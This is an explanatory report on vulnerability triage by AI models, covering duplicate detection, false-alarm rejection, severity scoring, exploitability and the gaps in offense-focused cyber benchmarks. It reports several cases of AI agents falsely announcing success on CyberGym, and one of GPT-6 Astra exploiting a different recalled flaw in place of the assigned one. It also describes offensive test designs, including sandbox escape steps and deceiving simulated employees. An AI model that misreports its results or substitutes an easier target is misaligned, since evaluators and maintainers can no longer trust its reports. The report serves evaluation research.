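# Vulnerability triage as an AI capability: removing duplicates, rejecting false alarms, rating severity and judging exploitability

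## From a reported flaw to a decision

Vulnerability triage means deciding what to do with a claim that a piece of software has a security flaw. Such a claim is called a finding, and it can come from a scanning tool, a person or an AI model. The person or system doing the triage judges whether the flaw has already been reported, whether it is real, how much harm it could do, and whether an attacker could exploit it and probably will. These judgments determine who fixes which flaws, and in what order.

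AI models now do much of the work of finding software flaws, and they find them in large numbers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on searching widely used software with its own model, reports an estimated 23,019 flaws from open-source projects alone and names verification, disclosure and patching as the new limits on progress. Models also write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. According to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), triagers used to take clear prose and sound structure as signs of a serious report, but a language model supplies both whether or not the flaw is real. The obvious response is to have AI models do the triage too.

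### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave, such as a spreadsheet rounding a total wrongly. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm by reading or changing data they should not see, or by knocking a system offline. For example, a web server has a vulnerability if it hands over other people's files when a visitor types an odd address. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a condition should not count as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, meaning that it gives an attacker no extra access, makes nothing less available and breaks no other security policy. The rules otherwise leave much to judgment, and they state that disagreement is expected.

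A proof of concept is an input or script that triggers a flaw, most often crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a lot of work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build a working attack from a triggering input, and describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides progress toward an exploit into 16 measurable steps, from running the faulty line of code, through crashing the program, to executing code of the attacker's choosing.

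The evidence that comes with a finding depends on how it was found. Static analysis tools read code without running it and flag places that match a dangerous pattern, which may or may not be real flaws. Fuzzers feed malformed inputs to a running program until one breaks it, so their findings already include an input that reaches the defect, as *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out. A language model can work either way, depending on whether its operator lets it run the program or only read it.

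Two catalogues give people a common way to refer to software flaws. A CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one particular flaw that someone has made public or soon will. CVE-2026-5194, for instance, is a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates. The maker of the affected software often issues the identifier. A CWE category (for Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies a type of mistake. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, gives the example of CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write", in which a program writes past the end of the memory it set aside. Thousands of separate flaws can share that category, so two reports with the same CWE may not describe the same flaw.

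### Who does the triage

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, usually do the triage for open-source software. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises them to set up a vulnerability management team and a private channel for reports. Some maintainers who received reports from Project Glasswing asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies have product security teams and may also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, treats running a bounty in-house and outsourcing it as equally acceptable. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell outsourced bounties, where the platform's analysts see each report first.

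A report can therefore go through two rounds of triage, first by the bug bounty platform and then by the company whose software is affected, and platforms define "Triaged" differently. In Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, it means that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed the report as valid and unique. In HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that has passed the platform's analysts waits for the customer to review it and validate its severity, and becomes "Triaged" only when it is sent for repair. Even then, it occasionally turns out to be a duplicate. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* instructs staff to "Trust but verify". They check the platform's validation, close duplicates and calculate the severity score themselves.

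### One finding, four judgments

In an invented example, an AI model reads the code of an open-source library that shrinks uploaded photos into thumbnails, then sends the maintainer a report. To decide how much memory a picture needs, the library multiplies width by height and stores the result in a 32-bit number, which cannot hold anything above 4,294,967,295. At one byte per pixel, a file with declared dimensions of 65,536 by 65,537 pixels needs slightly more than that. The result wraps round to 65,536, so the library sets aside only 65,536 bytes for a picture that needs about 4.3 billion. The decoder then writes past the end of that space, over whatever is next in memory. The model classifies the flaw as remote code execution and rates it 9.8 out of 10, but includes no proof of concept.

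The maintainer first checks whether someone has already reported the flaw, comparing the new report with the project's old reports, the public CVE list and the history of changes to the code. The result is either "new" or a link to an earlier report. Two findings are duplicates if one repair would resolve both. The CVE Program asks whether two flaws are "Independently Fixable", and under its rules an integer overflow and a buffer overflow that happens only because of it count as one vulnerability. An old report about the overwritten memory and a new one about the bad multiplication would therefore be the same finding, though they describe different lines of code. The report the maintainer has on file is instead about the library trusting a false length for the colour palette. It has the same CWE category and much the same crash as the new report, but repairing the palette code would not fix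 the multiplication, so the new finding is not a duplicate.

A project that misses a duplicate investigates the same flaw twice and may pay a second bounty. Merging reports of two different flaws is worse, because the project fixes one flaw and records both as fixed. Public records are also incomplete, because projects often fix security flaws without an advisory or a CVE identifier. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* notes that a language model can present one of these fixed flaws as a new discovery, with no public record to contradict it.

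The next step is to check whether the flaw is real. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a report as basically an assertion and tells the recipient to replicate its main claims. This requires the code at the reported version, a way to build and run it, and a proof of concept if there is one. The result is a verdict of valid or invalid, or a request for more information. Here the maintainer looks for a check that would stop the fatal width from reaching the multiplication. Such a check would make the finding a false positive, even though every line it quoted was genuine. The maintainer finds that the library refuses pictures wider than 30,000 pixels when it loads them from disk, but not when they arrive over the network. The maintainer builds a picture with the fatal width, sends it over the network, and the library crashes.

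*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of failed finding that organizations tend to lump together as false positives: faulty testing logic, intended behaviour, real defects with no practical risk, and side effects of the test set-up. AI reviewers already work from similar lists. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reprints a prompt that asks a model to label a finding as true positive, false positive, fixed, uncertain or duplicate. The prompt forbids the model to run anything and includes a warning that models tend to see bugs and overrate severity. A reviewer under those rules would have had to find the gap in the guard by reading alone.

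Wrongly rejecting a real bug does more harm than investigating a false alarm. Ellis (2026), who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, writes in *Needle problem?* that a false positive wastes an hour, while a wrong rejection loses the bug and the goodwill of the researcher who reported it, and may lead to a break-in by the next person to find it. Triage teams that reason this way give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which works as long as plausible but false reports are rare. According to figures Ellis relays from a talk, Microsoft's queue receives around 10,000 submissions a month, an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that an issue does not exist, and the "nothing to fix" rate has fallen from 42% to 24%. Even at 24%, rejecting these reports takes about 2,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of about fifteen people.

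The maintainer then rates the severity of the confirmed flaw, based on how an attacker reaches it and what the attacker gains. The score is usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The 9.8 in the report is correct only if a stranger on the internet can take over the machine, and the maintainer has only seen a stranger crash it. Under CVSS version 3.1, a crash that anyone can cause remotely, with no login and no effect on data, scores 7.5. A careful rater could choose 7.5, or keep the 9.8 if they believe that memory corruption should count as a takeover until someone proves otherwise.

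A wrong severity score puts a flaw in the wrong place in the repair queue. Errors that fall evenly on both sides do limited damage. According to *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a rater who consistently scores too high is worse, because this reorders the queue without anyone noticing. Phrases in bounty reports such as "could lead to remote code execution" encourage this overrating. CERT/CC warns against fixed cutoffs, such as ignoring everything below 7.0, because no scoring system is that precise.

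The last step is to judge exploitability, which is whether an attacker could use the flaw in a given version, configuration and deployment. This depends partly on whether attackers can reach the faulty code. A newspaper that makes thumbnails only of its own photographers' pictures may run the same code as a dating site that accepts uploads from anyone, but only the dating site is exposed to strangers. It also depends on what attackers can do once they reach the flaw. A decoder that writes billions of bytes past its memory will normally crash before the attacker gains anything. To get further, the attacker would need a picture that makes the decoder stop early, after overwriting something useful, and then a way around the operating system's defences. Working that out can take an expert far longer than the previous three steps together.

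Exploitation likelihood is the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within a stated period. Estimating it requires evidence about both the flaw itself and activity around it. CISA's guide to a decision method called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) distinguishes between flaws with no sign of exploitation, those with a public proof of concept, and those under active exploitation. The method produces a priority, which in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* ranges from "Defer", meaning no action for now, to "Immediate", which may mean pausing normal operations. Overrating the danger diverts staff to an emergency response while another flaw waits, and underrating it leaves a flaw unfixed while attackers are already trying to exploit it. The assessment also becomes outdated once the maintainer publishes a fix, because anyone can read the fix to learn where the flaw was.

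Organizations do not all take the steps in this order. Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) puts the duplicate check before replication. Anthropic reproduces each finding and reassesses its severity before looking for an existing fix. Which order takes less work presumably depends on how many duplicates arrive and how long a reproduction takes.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a checker, human or AI, goes through 1,000 findings and accepts or rejects each one. These counts are invented.

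| | Accepted as real | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No real flaw | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of findings in the queue before triage that are real flaws, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker accepts, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false negative rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of false alarms that the checker accepts, here 90 of 900, which is also 10%. Precision is the share of accepted findings that are real flaws, here 90 of 180, or 50%.

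In a queue of 1,000 findings of which 100 are real, a checker that is right 90% of the time on both real flaws and false alarms still does poorly. Half the findings it accepts are false alarms, because there are nine times as many false alarms as real flaws for it to misjudge. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate (the share of findings that are real), precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The same checker's precision rises to 90% if half the findings are real and drops to about 8% if one in a hundred is. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. Accuracy can also mislead, since a checker that rejected all 1,000 findings would be right 90% of the time but find no flaws.

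The base rate of real flaws in a triage queue is the precision of whatever filled it. A more precise bug-finder therefore makes triage easier, at least per report, even if the triager doesn't improve.

Research on how well AI models make the four judgments is uneven. The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) found many studies of severity scoring but fewer of prioritization, the task that would change what gets fixed first, and the prioritization results came with more caveats. Attack skill is easier to test because a computer can usually check whether an exploit works, whereas no crash or captured file proves that a finding deserved rejection. Anyone choosing a model to work through a queue of reports would also want to know whether skill at finding and triggering vulnerabilities predicts skill at judging them.

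## What offense-focused tests score and what they leave out

AI developers and government testers measure a model's security skills mainly with offense tests, which give credit for triggering flaws, exploiting them or chaining several into a break-in. An automatic check, called an oracle, usually scores these tests. It runs the model's output and looks for an effect that would be hard to fake, such as a crash or a stolen secret.

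### Triggering a flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Most are memory errors, and all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers against open-source software. For each flaw, the model receives the source code from before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a description with a median length of 24 words. It must write an input file that triggers the flaw. It can try a file, read the program's output and try again.

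The grader runs the file on two builds of the program, one from just before the fix and one from just after. Both contain sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The file passes if it crashes the older build but not the newer one. A crash in the older build could come from any bug, but if the file doesn't crash the newer build, the crash almost certainly came from the flaw that the fix repaired. In the thumbnail example, a picture with the fatal width would pass, while one with a false palette length would fail because it would crash both builds.

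CyberGym scores reproduction, which is only part of discovery, because someone else has already found the flaw, confirmed it and described roughly where it is. A harder setting, level 0, withholds this description. There, the 2025 model GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9% when it had the description.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses the harder setting as its standard. Each of the 60 tasks in its proof-of-concept track supplies the source code and the program but no description and no crashing input. It uses the same check on two builds as CyberGym, so a model that finds a different genuine flaw fails if the newer build still contains that flaw, because the model's input crashes both builds. CyberBench also counts refusals as failures, so a low score may reflect a provider's safety rules. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74.6% when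 run under Anthropic's access program for vetted security researchers and 55.4% without it.

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to what they call the full lifecycle of a vulnerability, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. Their lifecycle consists of discovery, a proof of concept and a patch, with no stage for deciding whether a finding is a duplicate or which of two findings to fix first.

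### From a crash to control

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with Chrome's usual defenses for the engine switched on. The model receives the fix and a description of the flaw. The benchmark's 16 steps fall into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining limited control over memory inside V8's protective sandbox, getting out of that sandbox, and running code.

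Most of the steps above a crash have a test based on a random secret. To show that it can read memory anywhere in the process, the model supplies a function. The grader hides a random 64-bit number outside the sandbox, passes its address to the function and checks that the function returns the number. For the last step, the model must make the program's main thread rename itself to a random string that the grader has just generated, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. A step counts only if it works in three rounds with fresh secrets, but the model can call the grader any number of times and keeps credit for each step it achieves.

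These checks establish what the model did but not which flaw it used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a case in which Astra received the description and fix for CVE-2023-6702 and failed to exploit it. Astra then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that one to run its own code. A maintainer could not have learned anything about CVE-2023-6702 from the successful attack. Astra's overall score on ExploitBench was 100%, and OpenAI believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated it.

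The ExploitGym benchmark checks both whether an exploit works and whether it uses the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gave the model an input that triggers each one. The model must obtain a secret string, called a flag, that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reads the full log of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, captured 226 flags, of which the judge accepted 157. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which the judge accepted 120.

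The judge's task is similar to recognizing a duplicate, because it has to decide whether two pieces of evidence concern the same flaw. On 58 attempts labeled by human experts, GPT-5.5 as the judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. But the judge had the complete log, the exploit files and the original triggering input, which is far more than a maintainer gets with two bug reports. Nobody scored the models under test on this task, so the result doesn't measure their ability to do it.

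ExploitGym also contains many flaws that nobody can use to take control of the target. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relays the benchmark builders' estimate that 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code when the usual defenses are off. A model that correctly answers "not exploitable" on the remaining 270 to 360 tasks scores zero on them.

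Wang and colleagues found in the logs that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of Opus 4.7's early verdicts were presumably right and others wrong, but the published score cannot separate them because it treats a correct "no", a wrong "no", a refusal and a timeout alike. The benchmark's builders would also have had difficulty grading the verdicts, since they don't have a confirmed exploit for every exploitable flaw.

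The same benchmark shows how much exploitability depends on configuration. Mythos Preview's attacks succeeded 157 times, but only 45 still worked when the builders repeated them with standard defenses switched on. A model that could predict which attacks would still work would be very useful to a defender, but the benchmark doesn't test this ability.

### Attacks on whole systems

A break-in usually involves many steps, and a full operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, built *CyScenarioBench* to measure whether a model can complete such an operation. The company studies real incidents, maps the routes an attacker could have taken, and builds new simulated organizations around those routes. The organizations include websites, monitoring tools and simulated employees the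 model can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have seen them in training. Besides success, it records wrong turns, dead ends, and cases where the model acted as though something impossible had happened.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs two similar simulated networks called "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". According to Epoch AI, the Institute scores an agent by the average number of attack steps it completes, out of the number needed for a full takeover. Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model tested by June 2026 failed all ten.

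Models in these tests have to choose which stolen password to try on which machine, and whether to push further into one system or move to another. This resembles triage, but the models are prioritizing as attackers, who can ignore any flaw that isn't on a workable route, while a defender has to decide about every flaw.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* comes closest to testing exploitability as a defender would understand it. It gives the model a real phone, database or web service to attack, with a fixed starting position and a goal such as reading the owner's messages. Nobody plants a flaw or suggests a route. A hidden value that appears only when the model reaches the goal confirms success. Irregular chose this design because a flaw in the code may be harmless in the deployed system, so the model has to show that it can exploit the flaw there.

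Partial progress is harder to score. On some phones, Irregular installs an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning while it attacks the browser, the model has probably crossed a security boundary. Human experts interpret cases like this, with help from an AI scoring agent calibrated against their grades.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the 140 that Astra didn't solve may have no solution, since nobody knows in advance whether a way in exists. A model that reported "this phone is secure against that attack" could be correct, but there would be no way to score that answer.

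### What earns no points

The table shows whether and how each test scores the four triage judgments. "Only by" means that a model gets credit for demonstrating that the answer is yes but can't get credit for correctly answering no.

| Test | Is it new? | Is it real? | How severe is it? | Can an attacker use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Not scored | Only by triggering it | Not scored | Not scored |
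| CyberBench, proof-of-concept track | Not scored | Only by triggering it | Not scored | Not scored |
| ExploitBench | Not scored | Only by triggering it | Not scored | Only by exploiting it |
| ExploitGym | Not scored | Known in advance | Not scored | Only by exploiting it |
| CyScenarioBench | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack |
| UK AI Security Institute ranges | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack |
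| FrontierCyber | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack | Not scored | Only by using it in an attack |

Every flaw the model reads about in CyberGym and ExploitBench is real, so its precision is 100% no matter how many false alarms it would accept elsewhere. A model that believed every report would lose no points, and nobody can calculate its false positive rate because the tests contain no false reports.

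Wrong claims also carry no penalty. On CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found that agents repeatedly declared success too early or incorrectly. An agent that falsely announces success scores zero, the same as one that reports failure. Some tests go further and count only the best of many attempts. OpenAI's private simulated networks, as Epoch AI describes them, count as solved if any of 16 attempts works. A model with a 5% chance on each independent attempt would solve such a network 56% of the time. Counting the best attempt is a sensible way to measure danger, since a real attacker can also retry. But a maintainer who received those attempts as bug reports would have to reject, on average, 19 for every valid one.

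The people who build and run the tests do much of the triage themselves. When preparing CyberGym, Wang and colleagues removed tasks that shared a fix and had similar crash traces, so that models would not be tested on the same flaw twice. During the evaluation, 759 of the models' inputs crashed programs that already had the fix. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version, and manual analysis reduced them to nine distinct new flaws. The team also ran two models on 431 projects without giving them a particular flaw to look for. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct flaws. The benchmark scores models on producing crashes, not on reducing them to distinct flaws.

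Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash each model can produce on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. A model could reach the top tier and still be bad at rating the severity of other people's findings.

BountyBench, which Stanford AI Lab presents as a test of both attack and defense, values an agent's successes in dollars, based on what companies paid for the flaws it includes. Companies generally pay more for more serious flaws, so the payments roughly indicate severity. But the agent's tasks are to detect, exploit and patch flaws, and none of them involves estimating the payment or the severity.

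Anthropic's Firefox 147 test includes some implicit triage. It gives a model a set of bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and counts how often the model builds a working exploit, so the model has to choose which bugs to pursue. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a flyingpenguin blog post attacking Anthropic's claims, quotes the company's system card for Mythos Preview on how Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose. Sonnet picked out the same two bugs as the best candidates but could not exploit them. When testers removed those two, its score rose because it spent more effort on the others and had more success with them. Choosing good bugs had therefore lowered its score. The post concludes that Sonnet has the same triage ability as Mythos. Two bugs are weak evidence for that, but the episode does show that a model can recognize a promising flaw without being able to exploit it.

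In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous systems competed to find and repair software flaws. They could also earn points for judging whether static-analysis reports were correct, and inaccurate submissions lowered their scores.

In CyberBench's patching track, the model receives a crashing input and must repair the code. The grader compares the repaired program with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs, so a repair that stops the crash by breaking something else fails. The proof-of-concept track does not penalize this kind of error. An offense test with a similar penalty for false alarms would be much closer to triage.

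### Inventories and system cards

These omissions are typical of the field. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index of model ability. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one is explicitly about defense. Microsoft's CTI-REALM, the defensive benchmark, gives a model written reports on how attackers operate, has it write rules for detecting them in the activity logs of computers and cloud services, and scores how well the rules work from 0 to 1. This tests whether a model can help spot intruders, but not whether it can judge a reported flaw.

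Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at building exploits. It thought the model's advantage at finding vulnerabilities probably lay more in a lower false positive rate and better prioritization. No benchmark in the index measured either. The evidence came from organizations' accounts of using the model, which are useful but hard to compare across models.

AI companies use much the same tests to decide how dangerous a new model is. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra lists six automated cyber evaluations: ExploitBench, a private version of it with flaws from June to August 2026, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench. The first four score a model for triggering or exploiting flaws. OpenAI dropped its older capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because models had come close to the maximum score. It also had experts test Astra against well-defended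 browsers and operating systems, and commissioned Irregular to assess the model with three offensive test suites.

Of those four, SEC-Bench Pro comes closest to triage, though the triage again happens in the grading. It contains 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Its public grader runs a model's proof of concept on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, then tries to determine whether the crash came from the intended source files. OpenAI found this too unreliable for identifying root causes, so it added an AI agent that audits the attempt and checks whether fixing the intended files stops the proof of concept from working, which is nearly the same as the CVE Program's test for duplicates.

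Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has four cyber capability evaluations, none of which tests triage: ExploitBench, the OSS-Fuzz crash ladder, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Another heading, "Vulnerability finding evaluations", is in the part of the chapter on safeguards. The false positives discussed in the card's summary are harmless requests that the company's safety filters blocked. Epoch AI reports that Google's safety assessment of the earlier Gemini 3 Pro included CyScenarioBench, on which the model scored 0%.

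### Why test builders chose attacks

A system card exists largely to show whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. A model that met this threshold would be no safer if it also raised many false alarms. Wang and colleagues caution in ExploitGym that a higher score indicates greater ability to exploit flaws, or greater risk, and not necessarily a better or safer model.

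The other reason is that successful attacks are easier to check automatically. In the CyberGym paper, Wang and colleagues say they chose reproduction partly because running the program reliably shows whether the model succeeded. Lee and Brumley insisted on automatic checks for every step of ExploitBench because they consider AI judges biased and inaccurate. Rejecting a false report has no equivalent check, and even a real flaw may never produce a crash. Lee and Brumley found that bugs in V8's compiler rarely caused crashes, because these bugs make the engine generate wrong code without breaking any memory rule at the time, and crash-based checks miss that.

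A test of false alarms, such as AWS's Deception Benchmark, also needs code that is known to be safe, which is hard to find. Even recently repaired code can be unsafe. In CyberGym's repaired versions, Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete official fixes. They also found nine new flaws by accident, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. A test that labeled this code safe would have penalized a model for correctly reporting a flaw.

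## Recognizing duplicate findings

The one-fix standard for duplicates suits maintainers because they should have to investigate only once when two reports lead to the same repair. Symptoms are a less reliable guide, since one flaw can crash a program in many places and separate flaws can crash it in the same place.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, turned the standard into a test that a computer can run. Two inputs show the same bug if both crash the program before a fix and neither does after it, provided the fix is "minimal". In the thumbnail example, the maintainer could fix the flaw by storing the result of the multiplication in a 64-bit number, or by refusing every picture wider than 30,000 pixels, however it arrives. Refusing wide pictures would also block any other flaw that needs one, so the test would count both flaws as one bug. Klees and colleagues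 concede that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective.

*PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge final. The organizers had planted flaws in the code that the network proxy shadowsocks-libev uses to read JSON, a common data format. Before reading the words "true", "false" and "null", the code checked that enough characters remained, and all three checks were off by one. PatchIsland corrected them in a single patch and treated them as one flaw, while the organizers had counted three. The system's developers call the equivalence of vulnerabilities "extremely subjective".

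### Grouping crashes

Much of the research on duplicates comes from fuzzing, which can produce thousands of crashing inputs for a handful of flaws. The oldest method uses the call stack, the list of functions in progress when the program crashed. The function that failed is at the top, followed by the one that called it, and so on. A tool computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the top few entries, called frames, and groups crashes with the same hash.

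Using too few frames can merge different flaws, while using too many can split one flaw into several. In the thumbnail library, the fatal width and the false palette length might both crash the same copying function, called by the same decoder, so a hash of the top two frames would merge them. A hash of five frames might also include the function that received the picture, so the fatal width would get one hash when it came from a web upload and another when it came from an email. The 2018 survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* describes tools that compute both a coarse hash and a fine one because no single setting always works.

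A second method compares code coverage, meaning which parts of the program ran. The fuzzer AFL records the jumps between blocks of code. It counts a crash as new if the run made a jump that no earlier crash made, or skipped one that every earlier crash made. One flaw that attackers can reach by two routes therefore counts twice. The method can also merge two flaws if the run that triggers the second makes only jumps recorded in earlier crashes.

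Klees and colleagues tested both methods on cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated C++ names readable. They collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version, built 812 versions from the program's later history, and ran every input on each of them to see which change stopped which crash. Almost all the inputs came from nine bugs. Grouping these inputs by code coverage gave 57,044 distinct crashes, about 6,300 times the number of bugs, and stack hashing gave 595, about 66 times the number.

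Stack hashing also merged different bugs. About 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared hashes with other bugs. A team that kept one crash per hash could have discarded both inputs and missed the bug.

Those results are from 2018 and cover one program, but researchers still group crashes by stack. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on how many distinct crashes they can cause. It identifies each crash by the type of fault and up to three function names, because finding every crash's root cause by hand would be impractical. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one flaw can count as several if the model reaches it along different paths. A model could therefore earn the maximum of three crashes on a task from a single flaw.

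A third method is to test crashes against candidate patches. When PatchIsland received a new crash, it ran the crashing input on copies of the program that contained its earlier patches. If one of the patches stopped the crash, it treated the crash as a duplicate. It also tested each new patch against the crashes still waiting. In the competition final, where duplicate submissions lowered a team's accuracy score, these checks removed 65 of 105 crashing inputs. Another 17 inputs came from two flaws that PatchIsland failed to patch, so it could not group them.

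This method depends on the quality of the patch. One PatchIsland patch left a flaw in place and caught the resulting error, so the program returned nothing instead of crashing. Any other flaw that raised the same error there would have looked like a duplicate. Of the 14 patches the system wrote for flaws the organizers had not planted, 10 stopped the crash without correctly repairing the code. A patch that is too narrow causes the opposite mistake, because the same flaw still crashes the program by another route and looks like a new one.

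### Measuring the mistakes

Evaluators usually score a grouping by comparing pairs of reports. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs grouped together by the triager that are true duplicates. Pairwise recall is the share of true duplicate pairs that the triager groups together. A group of *n* reports contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose ten reports describe three flaws, with four reports of the first and three of each of the others. The correct grouping contains 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs of duplicate reports.

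| Grouping | Group sizes | Predicted pairs | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4, 3, 3 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Two groups of three merged | 4, 6 | 21 | 12 | 57% | 100% |
| Group of four split into pairs | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 67% |

After the merge, the maintainer investigates one report from the group of six, fixes that flaw and closes all six. Three of the closed reports describe a flaw that is still in the software. After the split, the maintainer investigates the first flaw twice and finds the second time that it is already fixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix bugs in operating-system kernels, also distinguishes hiding a bug from wasting triage effort.

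Duplicate crashes can hide other bugs when there are enough of them. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a study of fuzzers for device firmware, describes about 1,600 crashes that came mostly from one easily triggered bug. The researchers found a second bug among them and believe the original evaluation missed it because there were so many crashes. Evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same program had also missed it.

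There is also a case for merging when in doubt. When several groupings look about equally good, *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) chooses one with fewer groups, because people then have less to check and a bug wrongly merged with another will probably turn up again in the next round of fuzzing. That is reasonable for a fuzzer that runs again after every fix, but less so for a bug report from a stranger, who may not come back to test the new version. *TianoForge* (2026), which uses a language model to triage a firmware project's bug tracker, does not count doubtful cases as duplicates.

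Pairwise scores can stay high even when a triager loses a flaw. If 40 reports describe one flaw and the triager groups them with the only report of another, 780 of the 820 pairs marked as duplicates are correct. Precision is therefore 95%, even though the second flaw has been lost.

### Language models as judges

Language models can compare crashes or the text of reports. In GPTrace, a model turns each crash's call stack and sanitizer report into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and a clustering program groups the crashes whose lists are close together. Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. They scored the groups on purity, which falls when different bugs are merged, and inverse purity, which falls when one bug is split across several groups.

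| Tool | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Language-model representations of stacks and sanitizer reports | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 98% | 69% |
| DeFault (rebuilt by Herter and colleagues) | Blocks of code that ran | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | Simplified maps of the path through the code | 78% | 83% |

GPTrace splits one bug's crashes across several groups much less often than stack hashing does. Its advantage in keeping different bugs apart is less clear, because purity counts crashes rather than bugs, so putting a rare bug in a large group with other bugs hardly changes the score. On average, each bug shared a group with 0.7 other bugs under GPTrace and 0.5 under stack hashing. GPTrace also did poorly on xmllint, a program with eight bugs whose crashes follow long and nearly identical paths. It produced 22 groups, some of which mixed different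 bugs. With two other language models in place of OpenAI's, it put every xmllint crash into a single group.

Another approach is to ask a model whether two findings are the same. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes another AI Cyber Challenge system, in which three language models compared pairs of crash reports. The system treated two reports as duplicates if at least two models judged them to be the same.

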